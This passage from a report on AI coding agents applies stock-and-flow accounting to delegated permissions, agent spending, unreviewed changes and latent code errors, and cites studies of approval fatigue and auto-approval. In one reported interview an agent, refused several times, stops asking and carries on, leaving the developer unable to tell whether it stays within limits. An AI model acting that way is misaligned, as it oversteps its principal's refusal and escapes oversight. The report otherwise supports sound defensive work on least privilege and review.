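3. List every inflow and every outflow. Unreviewed changes come in through automatic approvals as well as through people in a hurry, and they go out when a person reviews them or someone removes the code. If the list has no outflow, the level can only rise. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveys 21 research papers and open-source systems, found that few of them let users change or withdraw a permission they had already given.
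4. Record each flow when it happens, with the date and the name of the item. Memory is a poor substitute, because people let many of an agent's actions through without much attention. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.
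5. After a week or a month, work out the expected level from the records and compare it with a fresh count.
6. Set a limit on the level and another on the net flow, and decide beforehand what to do when either is passed.

### When the count and the records disagree

Suppose a team starts the week with 50 merged changes that nobody has reviewed. During the week it records 30 more and reviews 20 from the backlog. The expected level is

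50 + 30 − 20 = 60

On Friday someone counts 66 unreviewed changes in the repository, six more than the records imply. If both counts are right, the extra six either entered without anyone recording them or are listed as reviewed when they aren't. In the first case, an agent could have merged code by a route missing from the list in step 3. In the second, a clerk or script could have mistaken an AI tool's approval for a person's.

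Six is the net error. Ten unrecorded arrivals and four unrecorded reviews would also give 66, and six of each would give exactly 60, so a matching count doesn't prove that the records are complete. This is why step 4 requires names. The team can then compare the list of changes that should be unreviewed with the list of those that are, and identify each missing or extra item.

The team should start the next week from 66 and find out how the six unrecorded changes got there, because the total is growing by 16 a week, not the 10 shown in the records. If the team has set its limit at 100 changes, it would reach that limit in just over two weeks at this rate, rather than the four weeks calculated from the records.

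When a full recount is too much work, a team can estimate the backlog from a random sample. If it checks 100 of 1,000 merged changes and finds 12 without a review, its best estimate of the total is 120, but the true number could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 200. A sample of that size is enough to notice that a backlog has doubled, but it could not reliably detect a backlog of only six.

### Why both limits are needed

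A limit on the level alone gives a late warning, since the team may be adding 16 a week when it gets there. A limit on the net flow alone lets a bad situation continue, because a backlog of 500 that neither grows nor shrinks has a net flow of zero. The alarm also has to allow for the time it takes to respond:

alarm level = limit − net flow × response time

If the team needs two weeks to free up another reviewer, its alarm level is 100 − 16 × 2 = 68. With 66 unreviewed changes on Friday, it should start arranging for one now.

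Slowing the inflow works faster than finding reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes that institutions count the work that goes to accountable human reviewers, score how much attention it requires, and cap it at what those people can handle, sending anything above the cap by a separate route. It argues against the usual alternative, having AI check AI, because somebody must then verify the checker, and a person who signs off on the checker's word has approved something no one reviewed. It accepts that a cap isn't always necessary. For example, when a fixed medical staff uses AI to help with diagnosis, the number of cases depends on the patients, and reviewers may well keep up. No one has yet reported putting the proposal into practice.

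### Four quantities

How the account works depends on whether anyone can find out how much has built up. A list of permissions may already exist, and it is worth keeping because unused access still carries risk. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of the agent OpenClaw described the access they had granted as a cost even while everything was working as intended. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also wanted to be able to work out afterwards what an agent had done. Spending is harder to follow. Providers base their charges on the amount of text an agent processes, which *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found varies widely and is difficult to predict. Nobody can ever count the latent errors that remain, because finding one removes it from the stock.

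| Quantity | What flows in | What flows out | Can anyone know the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions (number valid today) | New grants, including those an agent passes on | Expiry and withdrawal | Yes, by counting, if the systems list every grant |
| Spending (money used since the start of the budget period) | Charges for models, tools and computing | Refunds only; the total restarts with each period | Yes, but late, when the charges or the bill arrive |
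| Unreviewed changes (merged changes no person has reviewed) | Merges without a human review | A later review, or removal of the code | Yes, by counting, once the team has defined a review |
| Latent errors (faults in the code that no one has found) | Faults in new code, including in repairs | Discovery, or removal of the faulty code | No, only by estimate |

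## Permissions delegated to AI agents

AI agents need permissions because the files, accounts and programs they work with belong to other people. A standing permission gives access until it expires or someone withdraws it.

### What people hand over and how it ends

| What the agent gets | How a person grants it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Files and folders | Opens a folder to the agent, or approves a request to read or change a file | The session closes, or someone removes the folder from the agent's settings |
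| Accounts, such as e-mail | Signs in once and accepts a list of uses | The sign-in expires, or the owner disconnects the agent |
| Keys (codes that software uses to prove it has access) | Creates a key and pastes it into the agent's settings | The key expires, or someone cancels it |
| Tools, such as a browser | Adds the tool to the agent's list | Someone takes the tool off the list |
| Standing approvals | Chooses "don't ask again", or writes a rule | Someone deletes the rule |

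Deleting the agent doesn't end all of this access, because a key stays valid until it expires or someone cancels it at the service that issued it.

The number of standing permissions depends as much on how long each approval lasts as on how often people give one. By Little's law, eight approvals a week settle at 416 standing permissions if each lasts a year, but average fewer than two if each ends within a working day. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users choose whether an approval covers one action, a whole session or longer.

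A permission can also be dormant. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a program checks most actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this mode suspends the user's broadest permission rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

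One grant may contain many permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must summarise the open issues in one code repository. It needs two read-only tools for that repository, but its token (a kind of key) also gives it every other tool in every other repository. Counting the token as one permission would miss most of this access, so a better unit is one action on one resource, such as "read the customer list".

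A permission such as "send payments" can be too broad, because it covers far more than "pay this supplier up to $50". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to narrow a permission, including limits on the tools an agent can see, the recipient or amount it can enter, the data it gets back, and the access it can pass to a sub-agent.

### Why the same request becomes riskier

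When someone approves an AI agent's request for a new permission, they judge one item of the inflow, but the risk depends on the whole stock of access the agent already has. For example, an agent may ask to send e-mail outside the company. If it can read only public web pages, the worst result is probably an embarrassing message. If someone gave it the customer list three months earlier, the same approval lets it send that list to a stranger. The approval prompt shows the e-mail request but usually not the agent's access to the customer list.

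A hypothetical AI agent starts with 12 permissions. Each week people grant it 8 more, with nobody approving more than two requests on a typical working day, and withdraw 3. The total grows by 5 a week, so after 26 weeks the agent holds 12 + 26 × 5 = 142 permissions.

If the manager halves new grants from 8 to 4 a week, the agent still gains one permission a week, because only 3 are withdrawn, and it holds 38 after 26 weeks. Grants would have to fall to 3 a week to stop the growth. If grants stay at 8 a week but every permission expires after two weeks, and nobody withdraws any sooner, the total settles at 8 × 2 = 16.

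The number of possible pairs of permissions grows much faster than the number of permissions. With n permissions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each permission can combine with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. There are 120 pairs at 16 permissions and 10,011 at 142, so about nine times as many permissions produce about 83 times as many pairs.

**A new permission forms a pair with every permission the agent already has.** Approving the 13th permission adds 12 pairs, and approving the 142nd adds 141, even if the two approval prompts are identical. Most pairs are harmless, and the number of pairs indicates how much a careful person would have to check, not how likely harm is. At a minute per pair, checking the 120 pairs among 16 permissions takes two hours, and checking the 10,011 pairs among 142 permissions takes about four weeks of full-time work.

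The same problem arises across several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by a company's agents may combine across departments. Three agents that each hold 16 permissions have a total of 360 pairs of permissions if they work separately. If they can pass information to one another, the total rises to 1,128, because any two of the 48 permissions can then be combined.

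A large stock of permissions can also make a refusal less effective, because the agent may have another way to reach the same goal. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits.

### How people answer the requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent, though the two counts may not be comparable. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents.

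Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people. The testers also worked in a test environment and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong.

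The company had an interest in these results, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It reported that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Academic surveys are broadly consistent with these findings, though they rely on self-reports. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

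Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers much more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Only one developer in five kept or checked a log of what agents did.

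*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses Anthropic's own records, found that experienced users of Claude Code increasingly let it run without any manual approval. It describes this as a gradual accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default setting they never wanted. Wu and colleagues point out that, in records from millions of sessions, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users were still paying attention, but interrupting an agent stops only its current action and leaves its permissions unchanged.

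Using settings files, Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule letting it run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. The figures don't include how many rules each person has or how often people delete them, so the total stock of rules is unknown.

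The way agents ask for permission pushes people toward standing approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the collection includes only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that "always allow" relieves fatigue but silently widens what the agent can do.

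### Access that nobody uses

One way to measure excess access is to compare the rights granted with the rights used. *Ajar* (2026) traces this method to a 2011 study that compared the permissions phone apps requested with the ones their code needed.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites two measurements of unused or excessive permissions. In one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. The vendor sells tools for managing access and benefits if the problem looks large, so this figure deserves caution. The other study found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had more access than they needed. That count includes workflows with only one permission too many, so it shows little about how much access was excessive. Neither figure is about AI agents, and nobody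 seems to have published a similar count for them.

Unused access is easy to overlook because logs record only actions. *Ajar* therefore tests security tools by attempting actions that an ordinary run would never include and recording which ones the tools allow. A supervisor following the accounting procedure should likewise take the starting count from settings and account pages, since an activity log would omit unused permissions, which are the easiest to withdraw.

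Removing most unused permissions causes no problems, but agents occasionally need some of them. An agent that helps close a company's books, for example, may use a permission once a year. A rule that withdraws any permission idle for a month would remove this one 11 months before the agent next needed it, and someone would have to grant it again.

### What official bodies ask for

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance on agents. The Australian edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), begins its list of security risks with privileges, the access an agent holds. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to avoid giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and recommended that a person review and approve what agents do. The testers' results suggest that approval gives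 limited protection after people have answered dozens of requests.

Advice published by New Business deals more directly with how long access lasts. It tells organisations to give agents the minimum access "for the shortest time required", to prefer temporary credentials, and to withdraw elevated access after a task. Organisations still have to decide how many days the shortest time is.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identity should last only for a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST is planning a project to demonstrate possible solutions.

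### Four ways to limit the total

An organisation can grant fewer permissions, review those it has granted, let them expire, or start every task with a fresh set. The table applies each option to the invented agent, assuming that every review brings the total back to 12 and that, under a fresh start, the agent does one task each working day and needs five permissions for it.

| Option | Requests to answer in 26 weeks | Permissions held | Possible pairs |
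|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 208 | 142, rising by 5 a week | 10,011 |
| Half as many grants | 104 | 38, rising by 1 a week | 703 |
| Review every four weeks | 208, plus 192 items to review | Between 12 and 32 | 66 to 496 |
| Expiry after two weeks | 208 | 16 | 120 |
| Expiry, with the original 12 always renewed | 364 | 28 | 378 |
| Fresh start for each task | 650 | 5 | 10 |

Granting less means fewer interruptions, and it is the only option that keeps the agent from getting the access at all. However, the agent gets stuck more often, or people do the work themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging any such limit by its wrong refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents. Rules written in advance may not make the choice easier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*,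 which had 113 participants, people who could write their own rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action did.

A scheduled review is the only one of the four that makes someone look at the whole list of permissions, so the reviewer may notice that the agent can both read the customer list and send e-mail. However, the total climbs between reviews, and a busy team may postpone them. Frequent reviews add less reading than one might expect. With a review every 13 weeks, the invented agent reaches 77 permissions each time, and reviewers read 154 items in half a year. Reviewing every four weeks adds only 38 items and keeps the total at 32 or below. Whether reviewers would read the list more carefully than they read single requests is untested.

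Automatic expiry works even if everyone forgets about it, although doubling the rate of grants would still double the total, to 32. If the agent always needs its original 12 permissions, people have to renew each of them every two weeks, which adds six requests a week, and the total settles at 14 × 2 = 28. Expiry can also interrupt a long job, which tempts people to choose longer periods. With eight weeks instead of two, the invented agent would hold 64 permissions even without renewing the original 12.

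Resetting permissions after each task keeps the total lowest, but it requires three times as many approvals as making no change. People could approve each task's five permissions together with its plan, which would reduce 650 requests to 130 decisions. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, so they may think harder about a set of permissions, though they may be objecting to the plan itself rather than the access it needs. Resetting also works only if tasks end, so an agent whose task is "look after the website" would keep its permissions indefinitely.

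Expiry is the best default for most agents, because it is the only option that limits total permissions without anyone having to remember to act or define where a task ends. Agents should need a new grant each time they access money or personal data or delete anything, since such requests are rare and mistakes do more harm. For read-only access to harmless files, an organisation could renew permissions automatically so that people can focus on the other requests.

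The request could also show which permissions the agent already has. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. A request to send e-mail could state, for example, "This agent can already read the customer list." Nobody has tested such a message, but people in the stock-flow experiments did much better when the question directed them to the comparison they needed to make.

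## Spending by AI agents

A manager can withdraw a permission from an agent, but can't take back money the agent has already spent. The agent spends it in many small charges that nobody approves individually, and the person who pays often sees them late.

### How the cost of a task builds up

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes, including its reasoning. An output token costs roughly five times as much as an input token, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*.

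Most of an agent's cost comes from input. In each round of work, the model reads the whole conversation so far, including the files it has opened and the results of the commands it has run. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens over 10 rounds and 1,640,000 over 40, which is about 15 times as much reading for four times as many rounds. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* calls this growth exponential, but if each round adds about the same amount, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

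Providers reduce the cost by storing text the model has already processed and charging much less to read it again. In the same paper's breakdown of the bills for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this discounted re-reading was still the largest cost in every phase of the work.

Anthropic lists other reasons why costs rise in Claude Code. After a long enough break, the model has to process the whole conversation again. A scheduled task sends the full conversation every time it runs, even if nobody is using the session. A team of agents uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when its members work in planning mode, because each keeps its own conversation.

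Tools can add their own fees, for example for web searches. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a service that lets agents find and pay for data and software within limits the customer sets (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

### Why one task can cost many times another

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compared eight models on 500 real programming problems, with four attempts at each. On average, the most expensive attempt at a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest by the same model, and some attempts differed thirtyfold. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Accuracy was highest at a moderate cost.

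*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the cost of the same task with the same settings typically varied by a factor of 1.34 above or below the average. The two results agree, because with that much variation the most expensive of four attempts would normally cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. A thirtyfold difference is an extreme case.

Experts' time estimates and agents' own predictions are both unreliable guides to a task's cost. About 7 percent of the problems that experts thought would take a programmer under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Agents' predictions of their token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. Testing a cheaper setup on one task doesn't help much either. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which repeated each task ten times, warns that a difference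 of around 10 percent on a single task may be noise.

Over a month, much of this variation cancels out. If a company runs 1,000 similar tasks, each with a spread of 1.34, the total varies by only about 1 percent. A large overrun therefore needs another explanation, such as more people using agents or people using them more heavily.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks. The engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th, and the heaviest users were largely the same people throughout. A newly released model accounted for 45 percent of all spending within two weeks. Differences like these don't cancel out over time, and a budget based on last year's users and models will miss them.

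### Budgets that ran out early

Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025, and by April they had used up the company's entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools. According to Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), a Chinese account of the overrun, 95 percent of the engineers used such tools every month, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 per engineer. Using a year's budget in four months means spending at three times the planned rate on average.

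Huxiu estimates the total at $24 million by multiplying about 6,000 engineers by $1,000 a month for four months, which assumes that spending was at its full rate from the first day.

Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month, as Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. If all 6,000 engineers reached that cap, the bill would be $9 million a month, 50% more than the $6 million Huxiu estimates. A per-person cap limits spending by the heaviest users, but the total still depends on how many people use the tools.

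Mint's *When AI costs spiral* repeats an AI consultant's claim to Axios that an unnamed client spent $500 million on Claude in one month after setting no limits. Anthropic says Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, and at that rate the bill would require 2 to 3.3 million developers. Even at $7,500 per employee, the monthly average Landymore gives for the heaviest-spending businesses, it would require about 67,000 people. The claim is doubtful given these figures and its reliance on one person's word.

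Some companies had encouraged the spending. Amazon closed a leaderboard of AI use after workers gave agents needless tasks to raise their rank, according to Mint. At JetBrains, an engineer who doubled their token use from one week to another made only about 10 percent more commits (saved changes to the code), though agents also did research and planning that commits don't record.

### The rate, the total and the unbilled money

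A manager needs to keep three amounts apart:

- The daily rate is a flow, in dollars per day.
- The total so far is a stock, the money used since the start of the month.
- The money committed but not yet billed is another stock. It grows as agents do work and shrinks as the charges reach the reports.

By Little's law, the unbilled amount equals the rate of spending multiplied by the billing delay. If agents spend $1,350 a day and each charge takes two days to appear, about $2,700 is missing from the reports at any time. An answer in the Google developer forum thread *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?* describes an extreme case in which a large job finished before the metering system had counted its tokens, and the customer's prepaid balance fell below zero.

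### A budget of $30,000

A hypothetical company gives its agents $30,000 for a 30-day month, or $1,000 a day on average. They spend $400 on the first day, and each day after that they spend $50 more than the day before.

| Day | Spent that day | Total so far | Total in a report two days late | Total at an even $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $850 | $6,250 | $4,600 | $10,000 |
| 14 | $1,050 | $10,150 | $8,100 | $14,000 |
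| 20 | $1,350 | $17,500 | $14,850 | $20,000 |
| 25 | $1,600 | $25,000 | $21,850 | $25,000 |
| 28 | $1,750 | $30,100 | $26,650 | $28,000 |

The budget is at risk on day 20 even though the total is $2,500 below the even pace, because the daily rate has been above $1,000 since day 14. Holding spending at $1,350 a day for the last ten days would add $13,500 and end the month at $31,000. To finish on budget, the company has to cut spending to $1,250 a day, which spreads the remaining $12,500 over ten days. If spending keeps rising, the month ends at $33,750.

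Someone who has overfilled a tub can open the drain, and the company in the cash-flow version of the laboratory task had receipts to offset its payments. But only an occasional refund reduces a month's spending total, so a manager can change only the rate of spending. The longer the manager waits, the larger the cut needed to stay within budget. By day 25, the remaining budget allows only $1,000 a day, while the agents are spending $1,600.

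Late reports hide the problem. On day 20 the manager sees $14,850, the total for day 18, and may conclude that $15,150 is left. That would allow $1,515 a day for the remaining ten days, more than the agents are spending now. If the manager let them spend that much, the month's total would be $32,650, over budget by the $2,650 spent on days 19 and 20.

The manager can correct most of the error by multiplying the daily rate by the delay and adding the result to the reported total. The latest rate in the report is $1,250 and the delay is two days, so the estimate is $14,850 + 2 × $1,250 = $17,350, which is $150 below the real total.

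### How late the figures are

The delay depends on which figures a company uses. Costs typically appear within five minutes in Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, which customers' own programs can query. Its cost figures leave out one class of service, Priority Tier, so a team tracking its spending must count that inflow separately. The figures for large organisations can take up to 24 hours to appear and may change for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API*. Google Cloud usually reports actual costs within a day but sometimes takes longer. AWS updates its billing data at least once a day.

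These providers' own delays are therefore normally shorter than two days, but a company that combines several providers' bills in one report could easily wait that long.

Reports can also fail altogether. Anthropic's *Outage in Usage Reporting* (2026) records that customers had trouble seeing their usage for more than eight hours on 3 and 4 March 2026. In Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*, an employee's spending for the month may read as zero when the real figure is temporarily unavailable, and a busy manager could easily mistake this for no spending.

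### Alerts, forecasts and hard stops

The table compares four controls in the invented month, on the assumption that alerts and forecasts rely on reports that arrive two days late, while the hard stop uses the provider's own faster count.

| Control | Day it takes effect | Spending that day | Daily spending that would still meet the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when a day's spending exceeds $1,000 | 16 | $1,150 | $1,257 |
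| Alert when the forecast, at the latest daily rate, exceeds $30,000 | 21 | $1,400 | $1,233 |
| Alert when the total reaches 80 percent of the budget | 27 | $1,700 | $550 |
| Hard stop at $30,000 | 28 | $1,750 | Nothing left |

**An alert on the rate of spending** comes early enough that the manager only has to stop the growth. Private DevOps, a blog for people who run cloud systems, recommends daily budgets for this reason. But a threshold that is too low goes off on every busy day, and one that is too high misses gradual growth. Anthropic suggests flagging people whose weekly spending jumps, for instance to three times the previous week's. In the invented month, spending grows only 1.6-fold from the first week to the second and 1.4-fold from the second to the third, so a threefold threshold would never flag it.

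Rate limits can also miss spending they don't measure. A limit on requests can stop an agent that keeps retrying, but it may miss one that uses many tokens in a few requests while working on a hard problem. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of an AWS announcement, therefore recommends limiting requests, tokens and connection time together.

An alert on total spending doesn't show whether the month's spending is on track to stay within budget. A company spending a steady $1,000 a day would reach 80 percent of the budget on day 24, a day earlier than the company heading for an overrun. AWS sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period, so a manager who misses it gets no second warning from that threshold.

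A forecast depends on what it assumes about future spending. On day 20, even with up-to-date figures, the average daily spending so far gives a month-end total of $26,250, the latest rate gives $31,000 and the rising trend gives $33,750. Only the first is under budget, and it is the least reliable when spending is rising because it gives the cheap early days as much weight as the latest ones. AWS needs about five weeks of data to make a forecast, so a company that has just introduced agents won't have one at first.

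**A hard stop** works even if nobody reads the reports, but it also blocks useful work. In the invented month, the agents would do nothing on the last two days. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests continue after an alert but return errors after a hard limit, and enforcement is not instantaneous. PPC Land reports that Google's spending caps for its Gemini models have a delay of about ten minutes, and that the customer pays for any usage that gets through. One developer reported charges growing by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost $100.

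Google Cloud also finishes and bills requests that are already under way when a cap takes effect. Each cap covers one service in one project, so an agent that uses several services needs several caps. If an administrator lifts a cap to let work continue, the cap won't stop spending again that month unless someone raises its amount. An administrator in a hurry may not realise this.

Caps may also malfunction. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a project with a $1,000 cap had reached $1,800 while its status was still green. This is one person's account, though another user replied that the limits had not worked for about a year.

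The best arrangement is probably an alert on the daily rate of spending, a forecast based on the latest rate, and a hard stop a little below the real limit. A separate limit on each task would catch the rare attempt that costs 30 times as much as another. The most expensive attempts were no more accurate than moderately expensive ones, so ending them early may not reduce accuracy much. However, hard tasks would probably reach the limit more often than easy ones.

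## Latent errors in AI-generated code

Spending reports may arrive days late, but no report lists the undiscovered errors in a program, so a team can only estimate how many there are.

Two levels build up when AI agents write code. The first is the review queue, made up of proposed changes, called pull requests, that are waiting for someone to accept or reject them. Sites like GitHub list the open ones, so anyone can count them. A pull request leaves the queue when someone merges it, with or without a review, when someone rejects it, or when its author abandons it.

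The second level is the stock of latent errors, the faults in merged code that no one has found. An error leaves this stock when someone finds it, even before anyone fixes it. It then joins the list of known bugs, which a team can count.

Merging a change removes it from the review queue and adds any errors it contains to the code. Suppose a team reviews 400 proposed changes a week, one in ten has an error, and reviewers catch half of the errors. Then 20 errors enter the code each week. If the team clears its queue faster by relying on a reviewer that catches only a third, about 27 enter each week, so errors build up faster even as the queue gets shorter. That catch rate is realistic. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers on 584 changes with one known defect each, the best systems found about a third of the defects.

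### The review queue

GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Many leave the queue with little review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by agents and found that 28.3 percent merged instantly, while others were abandoned because the agent stopped responding to reviewers' feedback. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. A short queue can therefore mean that reviewers are keeping up or that most changes bypass them.

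Faros AI, which sells software for analysing programmers' work, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the period of highest use, the median time in review was 5.4 times as long, and 31.3 percent more pull requests were merged without any review. The customers may have changed in other ways between the two periods.

At the software company that He and colleagues followed, the review queue seemed to recover after a slowdown. For the slowest tenth of merged changes, the time from the first saved code to the merge rose during 2025, peaking at about 66 hours or more, and fell in early 2026. It fell because fewer changes were getting written human comments and the rest took a faster route, though a manager might have concluded that reviewers had caught up. Among changes that did get such comments, the slowest tenth peaked at about 114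 hours and still took about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

Some projects have reduced the inflow instead. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers. Zed, which makes a code editor, has turned off pull requests for one of its products, Delta, where developers write and review changes in conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta in this way. This may well be efficient, but a project without pull requests has no list of waiting changes to count, so its team would need another record of what people have reviewed.

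### Code written and software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers in the adopter's own week might have been using AI privately.

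Developers using all three kinds of AI tool that researchers studied (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) saved 180 percent more changes and worked on 50 percent more projects. They published 30 percent more releases, but that figure excludes the effect of agents that work alone. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the researchers did not estimate this effect because those agents can't publish software. Without those agents, the increase in saved changes is about 140 percent, still far larger than the increase in releases.

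Agents that work alongside the developer increased pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent, so there were about 1.4 times as many pull requests per release. The extra pull requests could be piling up in review queues, going into larger releases, or being discarded. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing and launching, and estimate that extra AI output can replace very little of that work. Their data on flows can't show how many changes are waiting. The study is also observational, so some of the gain may come from developers who adopted a tool when they were about to do more work anyway.

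### Fewer errors per change, more errors in total

A hypothetical team merges 400 changes a week, and 5 percent of them contain an undetected error. The team finds and removes 12 such errors a week. It then adopts better AI agents, which double the number of changes and reduce the share with an undetected error to 3 percent, while the team still removes 12 a week.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
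| Changes merged each week | 400 | 800 |
| Share with an unseen error | 5% | 3% |
| Errors entering each week | 20 | 24 |
| Errors removed each week | 12 | 12 |
| Net flow | +8 | +12 |
| Added over 26 weeks | 208 | 312 |

The error rate has fallen by 40 percent, to 3 percent, but the number of changes has doubled, and the stock of latent errors is growing 50 percent faster. Fewer errors enter the code only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of changes rises. The rate would have to fall below 2.5 percent for the stock to grow more slowly than it did before, and to 1.5 percent for it to stop growing. At 3 percent, the team could also stop the growth by removing 24 errors a week.

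The example assumes a fixed outflow. If the team instead found the same share of its latent errors every week, the total would settle at a level 20 percent higher after the change than before.

Whether 312 errors are worse than 208 depends on who is affected. After 26 weeks, the 312 errors are spread over 20,800 changes and the 208 over 10,400, which is 1.5 errors per hundred changes instead of 2. A customer who uses one small feature is probably safer with the larger total. That total is worse for the company, which has to answer for every feature, and it gives an attacker who needs only one weakness more places to look. Code that nobody runs does little harm, and Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps in the large app stores but no increase in how much people used them.

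### Evidence that problems build up

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption from the first Cursor settings file in each project and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that did not adopt Cursor.

In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis (programs that check code for suspicious patterns without running it) rose by about 30 percent, and the complexity of the code rose by about 42 percent. Both stocks stayed high after the inflow of new code returned to normal.

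The extra warnings came mostly from the extra code. When He, Miller and colleagues controlled for project size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9 percent higher. Lines written with Cursor were therefore not clearly worse than other lines, as in the invented team.

The accumulated warnings also seem to slow later work. The paper estimates that doubling the warnings halves the number of lines a project adds in the next month, although the coefficient in its table corresponds to a reduction of about a third.

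In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems introduced by 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Every commit carried an explicit sign of an AI tool. They ran static analysis on the code just before and just after each commit, and counted a problem as introduced if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 problems, of which 89 percent were "code smells", such as unused variables, that make code harder to maintain. The rest were insecure patterns or mistakes that could make a program fail.

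They then checked the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 problems they could follow, 105,364, or 22.7 percent, were still there.

| Age of the problem | Problems followed | Still there |
|---|---|---|
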